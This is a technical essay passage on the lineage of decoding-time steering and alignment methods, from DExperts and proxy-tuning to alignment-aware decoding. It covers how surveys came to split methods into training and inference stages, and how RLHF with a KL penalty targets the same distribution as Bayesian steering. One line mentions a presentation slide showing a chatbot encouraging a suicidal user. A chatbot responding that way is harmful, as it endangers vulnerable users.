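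Llama-2 70B + (Llama-2-chat 7B − Llama-2 7B)

where each name stands for that model's log-probabilities. This is the DExperts formula with α = 1, and it approximates a tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter model that nobody has to train.

The untuned model in this formula serves as a baseline, whereas the toxic anti-expert was an example to avoid. Subtracting the baseline removes what the small model would have written anyway and leaves only the change that tuning made. This makes 1 the natural value for α. With that value, if all three models had the same size, the untuned one would cancel out and leave exactly the tuned model.

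Suppose someone asks where a musician was born. The large untuned model gives the right city a probability of 0.3, a wrong city 0.1 and the year of birth 0.6. The small untuned model gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the small tuned model gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Tuning has shifted the small model's probability from the year to the cities, but the two cities are still equally likely. Dividing the small tuned model's probabilities by the small untuned model's gives ratios of 1.8, 1.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives about 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14. The right city is now the most likely answer because the large model already favored it over the wrong city, and the ratios from the small models reduced the probability of answering with a year.

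Mitchell and colleagues derived the method from reinforcement learning. RLHF in effect reweights the untuned model's probabilities by reward. Conversely, any tuned model is the best solution for a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the untuned model's. The log ratio between the small tuned and untuned models can therefore serve as a reward for the large model. Their implementation rescales the probabilities at every token instead of over whole texts, so it only approximates the distribution they derived.

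They tested it on three families of models, using everyday requests and questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding the difference between small tuned and untuned models to a large untuned model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. The opposite combination, a small untuned model with the difference from a large pair, mostly improved helpfulness. This supports the common view that models learn facts in pretraining and how to respond in fine-tuning. It also shows a limit of borrowing from a small model, since some of the helpfulness gained from tuning seems to depend on the size of the model being tuned.

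The main assumption is that tuning would change the large model in the same way as the small one. That could fail if, for example, the small model learns during tuning to say it doesn't know the answer to questions the large model could answer.

In its related work section, the emulated fine-tuning paper compares its method with contrastive decoding but doesn't mention DExperts. It says that emulated fine-tuning, unlike contrastive decoding, uses the difference between two models' predictions to weight a third model's predictions, and needs no number to scale that difference. DExperts already had the first feature, since its experts also adjust a third model.

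The link to DExperts is much clearer in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024). Alisa Liu, Yejin Choi and Noah Smith worked on both papers, and the later one still calls the tuned model the "expert" and the untuned one the "anti-expert". For instruction-following, it again used Llama-2-chat 7B and Llama-2 7B as the pair, with larger versions of Llama 2 as the base models. The combination beat the small chat model on every test except one for toxic text, where it was 0.1 percentage points worse. The stated goal was to close the gap between an untuned model and its tuned version without changing, or even having access to, the large model's parameters.

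Proxy-tuning requires all the models to share a vocabulary, since it adds their logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by having every model predict the next byte. It combines Llama-3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned one-billion-parameter model from another developer's OLMo 2 family, and the combination consistently outperforms both the Llama model and the small tuned model. The paper also cites a series of papers for the terms "experts" and "anti-experts", beginning with DExperts.

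Another 2025 method handles vocabulary differently and uses no anti-expert. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from describing things that aren't in an image. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preferred and rejected descriptions and multiplied its token probabilities into those of a larger model. Where the vocabularies differ, they translate the small model's most likely tokens into the larger model's. Training took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for the three methods they tested that tune the large model itself. But without a model to subtract, the small model's general habits influence the text along with its preferences. In the earlier three-token example, multiplying by the expert alone gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which steers away from the first token much less than using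 the pair does.

### Subtracting a model's own earlier version

The most recent variant, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), uses no small models. It starts with a model that already follows instructions and tunes it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. At each decoding step, it compares the tuned model with the version from before DPO and chooses the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor.

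They do this because a tuned model keeps some of the old model's biases. Suppose the old model gives a worse response ten times the probability of a better one, and tuning raises the better one's relative probability fivefold. The tuned model still gives the worse response twice the probability. Choosing the response whose probability rose most relative to the old model would select the better one. To avoid nonsense, Berdoz and colleagues borrow the rule from contrastive decoding and consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the tuned model's most likely token. Apart from how it selects these candidates, the method is the DExperts formula with the old model as both base and anti-expert and an extremely large α.

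The following table shows how the models in the formula changed between 2021 and 2026.

| Method | Base model | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 tuned on non-toxic comments | GPT-2 tuned on toxic comments |
| Contrastive decoding | none | large model | small model |
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning | large untuned model | small tuned model | small untuned model |
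| Alignment-aware decoding | none | model after DPO | same model before DPO |

On one dataset, a reward model gave an average score of 8.45 to the most probable output of a three-billion-parameter Llama tuned with DPO, 10.03 to a version of emulated fine-tuning that used the same two models, and 13.71 to alignment-aware decoding. The score depended heavily on which model was subtracted. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama, subtracting its own earlier version gave a score of 19.27, while subtracting an unrelated one-billion-parameter chat model gave 13.08, slightly worse than subtracting nothing.

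Human raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to the DPO model's ordinary output in 58.7% of comparisons. This supports the method less strongly than the reward scores do. The raters made only 502 judgements across four rival methods, so if Berdoz and colleagues divided the judgements evenly, 58.7% is barely distinguishable from 50%. The raters also placed emulated fine-tuning about level with ordinary output, although the reward model had scored it clearly higher.

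In their main experiments, Berdoz and colleagues tuned only a small set of added parameters. When they tuned the whole model, the advantage shrank, and emulated fine-tuning scored higher in 3 of 12 comparisons. They suggest that full tuning builds more of the preferences into the model, leaving less for decoding to recover. Results were mixed for models tuned with PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. The method also roughly halves generation speed on a single GPU, because two full-sized models must run for every token.

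Berdoz and colleagues divide alignment methods into training-time and inference-time, and class their own as inference-time. They cite contrastive decoding, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, but not DExperts. A reader tracing the formula back to the detoxification of GPT-2 would have to go through one of those papers.

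## How surveys took over the division

Researchers often learn a field's categories from a survey instead of the original papers, so surveys are a likely route by which the division passed from the GPT-2 experiments of 2019–2021 to recent alignment papers such as that of Berdoz and colleagues. But the early surveys of controllable generation did not split the field into training and decoding, and they disagreed about where PPLM belonged. A 2024 survey used the two-way split that alignment researchers would recognise, but by then RLHF was already standard.

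### Sorting by part of the network

Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020), in *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, complained that research on the subject had "no unifying theme" and proposed one. They described a generator that starts from an initial state, reads one token at each step, updates its state and produces an output vector, from which it computes the next-token probabilities. They then sorted techniques by which of five parts of this process they change:

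- The external input is the state the generator starts from. A developer can attach a vector that represents a style.
- The sequential input is the token that the generator reads at each step. One storytelling system attached a vector for a personality to every token.
- The generator operations are the computation at each step. One system for captioning images had a separate set of weights for each style.
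- The output is the vector that becomes the next-token probabilities. Researchers had tried adding a vector for the topic to it.
- The training objective is the loss. A developer can add a penalty that grows when a classifier detects the wrong style.

Prabhumoye and colleagues placed PPLM under generator operations, in a passage on pretrained models, although they noted that it resembled the classifier penalty in the training objective. They placed beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling under the training objective, although they acknowledged that these are not used as a loss during training. The same category includes a 2016 dialogue method that affects only inference and that Li and colleagues later connected with contrastive decoding. The survey omits CTRL and the work of Ziegler and colleagues. It has no category for reinforcement learning, and one system that used rewards for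 style, meaning and fluency appears under output.

This scheme classifies a technique by where it acts in the network, not by whether it acts during or after training. That suited the systems in the survey, most of which were recurrent networks built for one task. Researchers had to train a model anyway, so they had little reason to treat "no further training" as a category. Prabhumoye and colleagues did warn that many of the techniques would be hard to use with a pretrained model without changing its architecture or doing expensive retraining.

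In *DExperts*, Liu and colleagues similarly dated the two directions, training and decoding-time, to the arrival of pretrained models. Once a large model exists that few people can afford to retrain, many users first want to know whether a method requires retraining. But pretrained models can't be the whole explanation, because Kikuchi and colleagues had already divided their length-control methods this way in 2016.

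### PPLM as a kind of fine-tuning

In January 2021, Lilian Weng, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the blog post *Controllable Neural Text Generation*. She divided the methods into guided decoding, prompt design and fine-tuning. Guided decoding included Hafez and the classifiers that Holtzman and colleagues used in their beam search. Fine-tuning included CTRL and the work of Ziegler and colleagues.

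Weng also put PPLM and GeDi under fine-tuning, in a subgroup of methods that tune a small additional component and leave the base model fixed. This makes some sense because PPLM follows gradients and GeDi needs a fine-tuned guide model. But she described decoding strategies as ways to change the output without modifying the model's weights. Both methods do this, so by that test they belong with *Hafez*.

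Guande He based a 2022 set of slides, *Controllable Neural Language Generation*, on her post and reused its three groups. A slide on harmful content, placed before the methods, shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user. By then at least some people were introducing controllable generation as a safety problem, but anyone who learned it from the post or the slides would have learned a three-way division in which PPLM was a form of fine-tuning.

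Two research papers from the same period come closer to a two-way split. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) contrasted PPLM's plug-and-play approach with Ziegler and colleagues' fine-tuning. In *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier work had focused on "directly fine-tuning the language model or utilizing an attribute discriminator", which is very close to Krause and colleagues' wording in *GeDi*.

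Qian and colleagues steered GPT-2 with prefixes, short sequences of learned vectors placed before the input, and presented them as an alternative to both sides of the division. Liu and colleagues had used their version of the division to argue for decoding-time methods. Dividing earlier work in two is a convenient way to introduce a new method, wherever that method falls, and this probably helped the division spread.

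### Post-processing

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, sorted methods by how the control signal works with the pretrained model. They had three main groups:

- Fine-tuning adjusts some or all of the model's parameters. It includes the work of Ziegler and colleagues.
- Retraining or refactoring trains a new model from scratch or changes the architecture of an existing one. It includes CTRL.
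- Post-processing leaves the model fixed and acts during decoding. It includes PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts.

Merging the first two groups gives almost exactly the division in *DExperts*. At one point, Zhang and colleagues called their third group "decoding-time approaches", the term used in *DExperts*. They cite that paper, so they may have taken the term from it, but it is also a natural description of methods that act during decoding.

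Zhang and colleagues thought post-processing had great potential, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues had given: large models are expensive to train.

They were less consistent about how well it worked. Their summary table lists post-processing methods as having better control, lower text quality and slow generation, but the introduction to the same part of the survey describes their text quality as better "to some extent". The individual results don't support either generalisation about quality. Human ratings of fluency fell when PPLM steered towards a sentiment, but ratings of linguistic quality rose when GeDi reduced toxicity.

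Speed varied just as much within the group. Zhang and colleagues reported that a method called Mix and Match needed almost 11 seconds to produce 20 tokens. It repeatedly proposes changes to a text and accepts or rejects each one based on scores for fluency, the wanted attribute and faithfulness to the source. At the speed Krause and colleagues measured for GeDi, 20 tokens would take about two seconds. These timings come from different experiments, so the exact ratio means little, but the two methods clearly require different kinds of computation, because GeDi never revises what it has written.

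The survey by Zhang and colleagues is hard to read as a two-way division mainly because it treated prompting as a type of fine-tuning. It included both handwritten templates, which involve no tuning, and prefix-tuning, which learns the vectors in front of the input by gradient descent. This was still an understandable choice in 2022, because a base model needed a carefully chosen template, and the more successful methods learned one from data.

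### From decoding to inference

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the two-way version of the division in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*. They classified methods by "the stage at which model intervention occurs", either training or inference, and sorted the methods in each stage into three groups.

The training stage consists of retraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Retraining includes CTRL, and reinforcement learning includes RLHF and InstructGPT, the model that OpenAI tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. The inference stage consists of prompt engineering, latent space manipulation (changing the model's internal activations as it runs) and decoding-time intervention, which includes PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts.

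| Survey | Main groups | PPLM | CTRL | Tuning on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2020 | five parts of the generator | generator operations | absent | absent |
| Weng, 2021 | guided decoding, prompt design, fine-tuning | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | fine-tuning, retraining, post-processing | post-processing | retraining | fine-tuning |
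| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | training stage, inference stage | inference stage | training stage | training stage |

In 2021, Liu and colleagues treated decoding-time methods as one of the field's two sides. In 2024, these methods were one of three groups on the inference side. Holtzman and colleagues had already used the word "inference" in 2019, but it now covered much more.

Liang and colleagues objected that the survey by Zhang and colleagues classified prompts under fine-tuning, which they said showed "a need for clearer distinctions". They moved prompts to the inference stage because prompting doesn't alter the model's parameters. The change corrected the earlier survey, but it also reflected the spread of instruction-tuned models. By 2024, prompting had become the most common way to control a model, and "decoding-time" was a poor name for it.

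Widening the label to include changes to activations also settled an old difficulty in classifying PPLM. Liang and colleagues classed it as decoding-time intervention, but it changes GPT-2's activations, so it fits their description of latent space manipulation at least as well. Under the wider label the choice hardly matters, because both groups are on the inference side.

The new boundary was not free of problems. Liang and colleagues put Auxiliary Tuning, a method from 2020, in the training stage. It leaves the base model's parameters fixed and trains a second model whose logits it adds to the base model's:

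p(next token) = softmax(base logits + auxiliary logits)

DExperts also adds logits from other trained models to those of a fixed base model, yet it is placed in the inference stage. The main difference is that the auxiliary model learns while its logits are combined with the base model's, whereas Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert in DExperts separately. Prefix-tuning also trains a small addition to a fixed model and is also placed in the inference stage. Neither the parameter test nor the amount of training explains all three placements.

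Comparing the two surveys method by method gives further disagreements about which side a method belongs to.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | fine-tuning | inference stage, prompt engineering |
| Inverse prompting | fine-tuning, under prompts | inference stage, decoding-time intervention |
| Khalifa and colleagues' method | post-processing | training stage, reinforcement learning |

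Inverse prompting uses beam search to generate several candidates and favours those from which the model can best predict the original prompt. This changes how the program chooses text, so Liang and colleagues' placement of it is easier to defend.

Khalifa and colleagues first define a target distribution that meets a requirement, such as the share of generated biographies that are about women, while staying as close as possible to the base model. They then train a new model to approximate that distribution. In one experiment, this raised the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues may have been thinking of the first step, in which the base model stays fixed and a formula reweights its probabilities. But the model that generates the text has new parameters, so by the parameter test this is a training-time method, as Liang and colleagues classified it.

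The two-stage scheme did not replace all the others. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) evaluates 12 techniques and groups them, following Lorandi and Belz, into complete training, fine-tuning, modification of the token distribution, prompting and hybrids. CTRL is in the first group and PPLM in the third. The study also includes a diagram of where in the model each technique applies control at inference time, a question Prabhumoye and colleagues asked in 2020. The question also applies to trained methods, since a user of CTRL supplies the control code when generating text.

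### Alignment's influence on the surveys

The surveys contain good evidence that ideas moved from alignment to controllable generation. The claim that alignment inherited the division depends on ideas having moved in the opposite direction.

The August 2023 revision of the survey by Zhang and colleagues has a section on instruction tuning, which it presents as a new approach to controllable generation and a way to "align the language models with user intents". Its main example is InstructGPT. The earlier methods in the survey aimed for a chosen sentiment or topic, while InstructGPT was meant to do what the user wanted in general. By treating both as forms of control, the survey classifies alignment's standard method as a branch of controllable generation.

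By 2024, alignment had also affected what surveys meant by good text. Zhang and colleagues had listed fluency, factuality, grammar and diversity as general measures of quality, whereas Liang and colleagues' 2024 survey listed fluency, helpfulness and diversity. One example in the 2024 survey starts with the input "His child is really stupid." GPT-2 would have continued this sentence, perhaps with more insults, and a method such as DExperts would have tried to make the continuation less toxic. In the survey's example, the model instead responds to the speaker and objects to the remark. Liang and colleagues also consider the reply "I can't answer", which they find harmless but unhelpful. Weighing harmlessness against helpfulness is typical of work on chat assistants and differs from detoxifying a continuation.

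The survey that states the two-way division most clearly also took techniques from alignment research. Its training stage includes Safe RLHF, and its examples of latent space manipulation include ActAdd, a method alignment researchers developed in 2023 that steers a model by adding a vector to its activations. Anyone who took the division from this survey in 2025 or 2026 was borrowing from a field that had already been adopting alignment methods for several years.

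The two fields could share a list of methods and still differ somewhat on what the methods were for. Liang and colleagues stressed that positive text is not inherently better than neutral text, and that the right output depends on the application. RLHF, by contrast, is meant to learn which responses people prefer overall.

### What the alignment papers show

*Beyond Tokens*, the 2026 survey of decoding methods, remains the clearest documented case of the division passing from controllable text generation to alignment. It cites the survey by Liang and colleagues, and the link is supported by their shared references to a training stage and an inference stage. Berdoz and colleagues and *Safety Context Injection* instead use "training-time" and "inference-time", which are too common to indicate a source.

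A chain of citations leads from a 2026 survey that covers alignment back to the papers of 2019–2021. Liang and colleagues credit the concept of retraining as a category to Zhang and colleagues, who cite CTRL, PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and the work of Ziegler and colleagues.

The chain is weaker evidence for the division than it looks, because the later papers took different things from the earlier ones. *Beyond Tokens* took the two-way split from Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues took only one category from Zhang and colleagues, who had three main groups, and listed the two-stage classification among their own contributions. When they introduced it, they cited no earlier paper that had divided methods by training and decoding. They included *DExperts* among their examples, which shows that they knew the method but not that they adopted its account of the field.

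The categories in other alignment papers also differ from those in surveys of controllable generation, despite the similar labels. For example, neither of Hanneke and colleagues' two categories covers conditional training, because the only training they include is reinforcement learning from feedback. A survey of controllable generation would almost certainly include conditional training, since CTRL, one of the field's best-known models, uses it. Hanneke and colleagues seem to have started from RLHF and looked for alternatives.

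Pan and colleagues divide the methods differently again in their survey of training-free alignment. "Training-free" is not equivalent to "inference-time", since GeDi and FUDGE act during inference but are not literally training-free. Emulated fine-tuning is harder to classify because it requires a small tuned model, which the user may be able to download instead of training. Pan and colleagues share Gehman and colleagues' concern with the cost of training, but anyone working with large models would have it, so it is little evidence of borrowing.

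Alignment-Aware Decoding shows that a technique and its classification can spread separately. The paper's formula can be traced back through proxy-tuning to *DExperts*, but Berdoz and colleagues could have learned the division between training-time and inference-time methods from anywhere.

### Other possible origins

The simplest alternative is that alignment researchers took the division from ordinary machine learning. Anyone who has trained a model distinguishes training from test time, when the finished model is used. See and colleagues used "test time" in 2019 to describe when weighted decoding acts, and Weng used it in 2021 for guided decoding. This explanation also accounts for the missing citations, because people seldom cite a source for what they consider common knowledge. But the citations would also be missing if researchers had absorbed the division from earlier papers and forgotten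 where they read it.

Resemblance alone therefore can't show that alignment inherited the division. Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment survey would use the two-way division with a probability of 95% if its field had inherited it and 80% if it hadn't. Finding the division would then multiply the odds of inheritance by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. The apparent rediscoveries by Kikuchi, Gehman and their colleagues suggest that the second probability is high. Shared unusual choices would be much better evidence. For example, if an alignment survey put Auxiliary Tuning under training but prefix-tuning under inference, as Liang and colleagues did, coincidence would be a less convincing explanation.

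RLHF research could also have produced the division by itself, because developers can use a reward model either for tuning or for best-of-n. Weng's post describes a 2019 dialogue project in which Yi and colleagues collected human judgements of a chatbot's replies and trained an evaluator to predict them. They used the evaluator to rerank candidates from a beam search, to fine-tune the chatbot, or for both together. A team working like this would have both training and inference methods without having read about GeDi or DExperts.

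Alignment's inference-time category probably combines methods from at least two sources. Best-of-n is a standard method in that category, but it has no separate place in Liang and colleagues' six groups, and their account of decoding-time intervention concentrates on adjustments made during text generation. Best-of-n probably entered alignment mainly through work on reward models, although Dathathri and colleagues had used much the same procedure alongside PPLM.

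Image generation contributed techniques, such as the gradient steering that PPLM adopted, more than categories. Liang and colleagues call the group that contains PPLM and FUDGE "classifier guidance", which is also the usual name for steering a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient as it generates an image. The name may be borrowed or may just be an obvious description. Either way, it covers only one way of intervening during generation and is no reason to group that method with prompting and contrast both with RLHF.

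Test-time compute, the extra computation a model does before it responds to improve its answer, became a prominent research topic too late to have created the division. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the model that made the idea widely known. Liang and colleagues had published their two-stage scheme the month before, and Liu and colleagues had contrasted training with decoding-time approaches more than three years earlier. Test-time compute may still have influenced the terminology. When a model can reason at length, sample many answers or revise a draft before it replies, "inference-time" describes what happens after training better than "decoding-time" does. This gave alignment researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 another reason to prefer the first term.

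## The shared target of training and decoding methods

PPLM alters GPT-2's activations during generation, while RLHF retrains a model on human judgements. Both start from a base model, add a score for the desired text, and need a weight that sets how much the score counts. Both also need some protection against text that scores well but reads badly.

| Ingredient | Controllable generation | RLHF |
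|---|---|---|
| Base model | usually GPT-2 | a pretrained model, often fine-tuned on good responses first |
| Score | word lists, attribute classifiers, expert minus anti-expert | reward model |
| Steering strength | the weight λ in *Hafez*, the power ω in GeDi, α in DExperts | 1/β |
| Protection for fluency | PPLM's KL term, discarding improbable tokens | KL penalty |

The correspondence goes further than a list of parts. Under certain conditions, RLHF and steering by Bayes' rule aim at exactly the same distribution.

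### The optimum of RLHF

Let π₀ be the base model, π the tuned model and y a response, ignoring the prompt to keep the formulas short. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

(average of r(y)) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where r is the reward and the average runs over responses from π. The KL divergence is also an average over responses from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the two terms combine into

average of [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

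Now multiply each of the base model's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the combined objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

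Suppose the reward is the logarithm of an attribute classifier's score, r(y) = log p(a|y), and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)/β) is simply p(a|y), and

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p(a|y)

This is Bayes' rule for p(y|a), with the base model as the prior.

The earlier example with three continuations illustrates this numerically. From base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and classifier scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, Bayes' rule gave 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With β = 1, the unchanged base model has an RLHF objective of −1.60. Always choosing the third continuation, which has the highest score, gives −2.41 because the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward. The Bayesian distribution gives −1.20, the maximum. Halving β squares the scores and moves the optimum to about 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50, while doubling β takes their square roots and gives about 0.38, 0.43 and 0.19. So 1/β corresponds to the power to which GeDi raises its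 classifier's score.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) used this equivalence to reinterpret RLHF. Researchers who treat decision-making as probabilistic inference already knew the result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any β. A reward model's score isn't a log probability, but adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because the constant cancels on division by Z. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward therefore puts exp(r(y)/β) between 0 and 1, and Korbak and colleagues interpret this value as the probability that a response is "optimal".

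This reading works mathematically, but it doesn't further justify the reward. Researchers can check a classifier's probability that a review is positive against labelled reviews, but the probability that a response is "optimal" is defined by the reward, so it can't serve as independent evidence for the reward.

### Choosing a target before choosing a method

Korbak and colleagues wanted to explain why RLHF needs a KL penalty. Without one, the model's best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the problem of a bad reward. For example, a model that answers every request for a poem with the same excellent poem has collapsed in this sense.

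"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" concludes that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models, and that closeness to a well-chosen target distribution explains RLHF's success. Its evidence is that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL penalty, while some methods that approximate a target without reinforcement learning work well. The paper separates two decisions that are easy to confuse: which distribution the developer wants, and how to sample from it.

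Khalifa and colleagues had already built their method around this separation in 2020. Their target stays as close to the base model as the requirement allows. If every text must have an attribute, the target is the base model with the texts that lack it removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. If only a certain share of texts must have the attribute, the target is the base model with the probability of each text that has it multiplied by a constant factor.

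In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment on biographies, raising the share about women from 7.4% to the target of 50% requires making each biography of a woman about 12.5 times more probable relative to other biographies. RLHF would have the same optimum with a reward of 1 for a biography of a woman, a reward of 0 for any other, and a β of about 0.4. Khalifa and colleagues calculated the steering strength from the 50% target by reweighting samples from the base model, whereas users of RLHF generally pick β by trial and error.

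### Two ways to reach one distribution

Statisticians have two families of techniques for drawing samples from a chosen target distribution, and Korbak and colleagues matched these to training and decoding methods. Variational inference adjusts a model's parameters until the model approximates the target, and they showed that RLHF with a KL penalty does this. Decoding-time methods belong to the other family, sampling methods, which leave the model unchanged and draw from something close to the target.

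Filtering is the simplest sampling method. The program draws a text from the base model, accepts it with probability p(a|y), and otherwise discards it and tries again. The accepted texts follow π* exactly. In the three-continuation example, the program accepts 30% of draws, so each accepted text takes 3.3 draws on average.

Filtering takes a lot of computation when the attribute is rare. If one text in a thousand has it, each accepted text takes about a thousand drafts. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled continuations to tune GPT-2 on human preferences. Filtering that many drafts at the same rate would yield about 2,000 texts. The developer has to train the model only once, but filtering requires the extra drafts for every new text.

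This description gives the division between training and decoding methods a firmer basis than convenience. It also makes the division less fundamental, since it treats both as ways to reach the same target, with the computation done at different times.

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues wrote of "fine-tuning and decoding-time approaches to LM alignment" and gave weighted decoding and PPLM as examples of the latter, citing See and colleagues and Dathathri and colleagues. So researchers were classifying tools from controllable generation as alignment methods four years before *Beyond Tokens*. But they cited those papers for the methods, not for the two-way split, and the parallel with statistics suggests that someone could have taken the split from there instead.

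### When training misses the target

The equivalence holds only if training finds the optimum, and in practice training may stop well short of it. Khalifa and colleagues knew the exact target for their biographies, but their trained model reached about 36% instead of 50%.

Their comparison with Ziegler and colleagues' method shows a worse failure. A classifier gave a reward of 1 for "very positive" text and 0 for anything else. Of 10,000 texts sampled from the tuned model, 4,418 were the same text, beginning "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", and another text appeared 3,560 times.

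This can't be the optimum of the objective. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every very positive text by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base model, and GPT-2 certainly doesn't use one sentence about journalism for nearly half of its very positive texts. In theory the KL penalty ruled out this collapse, but it happened anyway during optimisation. Khalifa and colleagues were running a rival's method, which might have done better with more careful tuning, but it was also less stable than their own in their 17 experiments with words, topics and classifiers.

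Developers may also stop training before it reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance from its starting point. A model whose training stops early needn't match π* for any β.

### When the base model rarely writes the right answer

Since π* multiplies the base model's probabilities, it gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the base model. Very unlikely responses are a more practical problem, because a method that chooses among samples can only choose a response it has drawn.

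Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use a variant of best-of-n that makes this cost explicit. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/β), instead of always taking the highest reward. As n grows, its output approaches π*. The remaining distance satisfies

KL(π*, soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

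where V is the variance of exp(r(y)/β) under the base model, divided by the square of its mean. In the example with three continuations and β = 1, V is 0.8, so the distance is at most 0.08 with 10 samples and 0.008 with 100. As steering gets stronger, V rises towards 9, because almost all the weight falls on a continuation that the base model writes one time in ten. The bound for 10 samples is then 0.64. If the best response had a probability of one in a thousand, V would approach 999. Strong steering and poor coverage thus make each other worse.

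Geuter and colleagues reduce the computation by drawing the samples from a smaller model. They add β log(large model's probability / small model's probability) to each reward, which corrects for the difference between the models. If the best sample scores too low, the large model generates new ones. On mathematics and science questions, the method cut total time by up to 28% compared with sampling from the large model and was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone.

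The method's theoretical guarantee requires far more samples than anyone would draw. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 1/β set to 5, guaranteeing a KL divergence below 0.1 would take over 200,000 samples, even if the two models were identical. The guarantee also covers only a single reasoning step, whereas the method chooses steps one after another. The measured improvements are therefore a better reason to use the method than the guarantee.

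### When the score doesn't look ahead

Token-by-token methods need a score for unfinished text. For π*, the exact rule is

π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π₀(next token | text so far) × average of exp(r(finished text)/β)

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish the text after that token. When r is log p(a|y) and β is 1, the average is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which is what FUDGE's classifier learns to predict. Raising that prediction to a power, as many methods do to steer more strongly, generally gives the wrong answer.

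The two-token example from the discussion of FUDGE shows why. The two equally likely tokens, A and B, led to the attribute with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so A's correct probability was 1/6. Suppose that every finished text clearly has or lacks the attribute, so the classifier scores it 1 or 0. Squaring these scores doesn't change them, so the target still gives A a probability of 1/6. But squaring the scores of the unfinished texts turns 0.1 and 0.5 into 0.01 and 0.25, and A's probability falls to about 0.04. With a power of 30, the setting in GeDi, it would fall to about 10⁻²¹ without GeDi's length adjustment.

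The texts produced this way may all have the attribute and so get excellent attribute scores. But the method almost never produces texts that start with A, even though one in six of the texts the user wanted does.

Token-level steering can avoid this in principle. Chen and colleagues steer vision-language models with a small model's token probabilities, and they prove that scores of this form can represent any distribution that an ordinary reward model can produce with a KL penalty. The hard part is learning scores that anticipate the rest of the text.

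### FUDGE's classifier as a value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function predicts the total reward that will follow from a given point. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, recast FUDGE's classifier as one. Their scorer reads an unfinished response and predicts the average reward it would receive if the base model finished it. During decoding, they compute

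p(next token) ∝ base probability × exp(λ × predicted reward)

Mudgal and colleagues trained the scorer in two ways. The first follows FUDGE but replaces the attribute label with each response's final reward. They prove that this leads towards the right value function, provided that the base model wrote the training responses. The second, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of an unfinished text equals the average of its possible values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can also learn from responses written by other models or by people.

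The resulting rule is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this is more restrictive than the objective used in RLHF. The difference comes from putting the average reward inside the exponential, where the exact rule averages the exponentials. In the example with A and B, with a reward of 1 for the attribute and 0 otherwise, A gets these probabilities:

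| Steering strength λ | Token-by-token rule | RLHF's target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

With gentle steering the two nearly agree. With strong steering, the token-by-token rule drops A, just as squaring the classifier's scores did.

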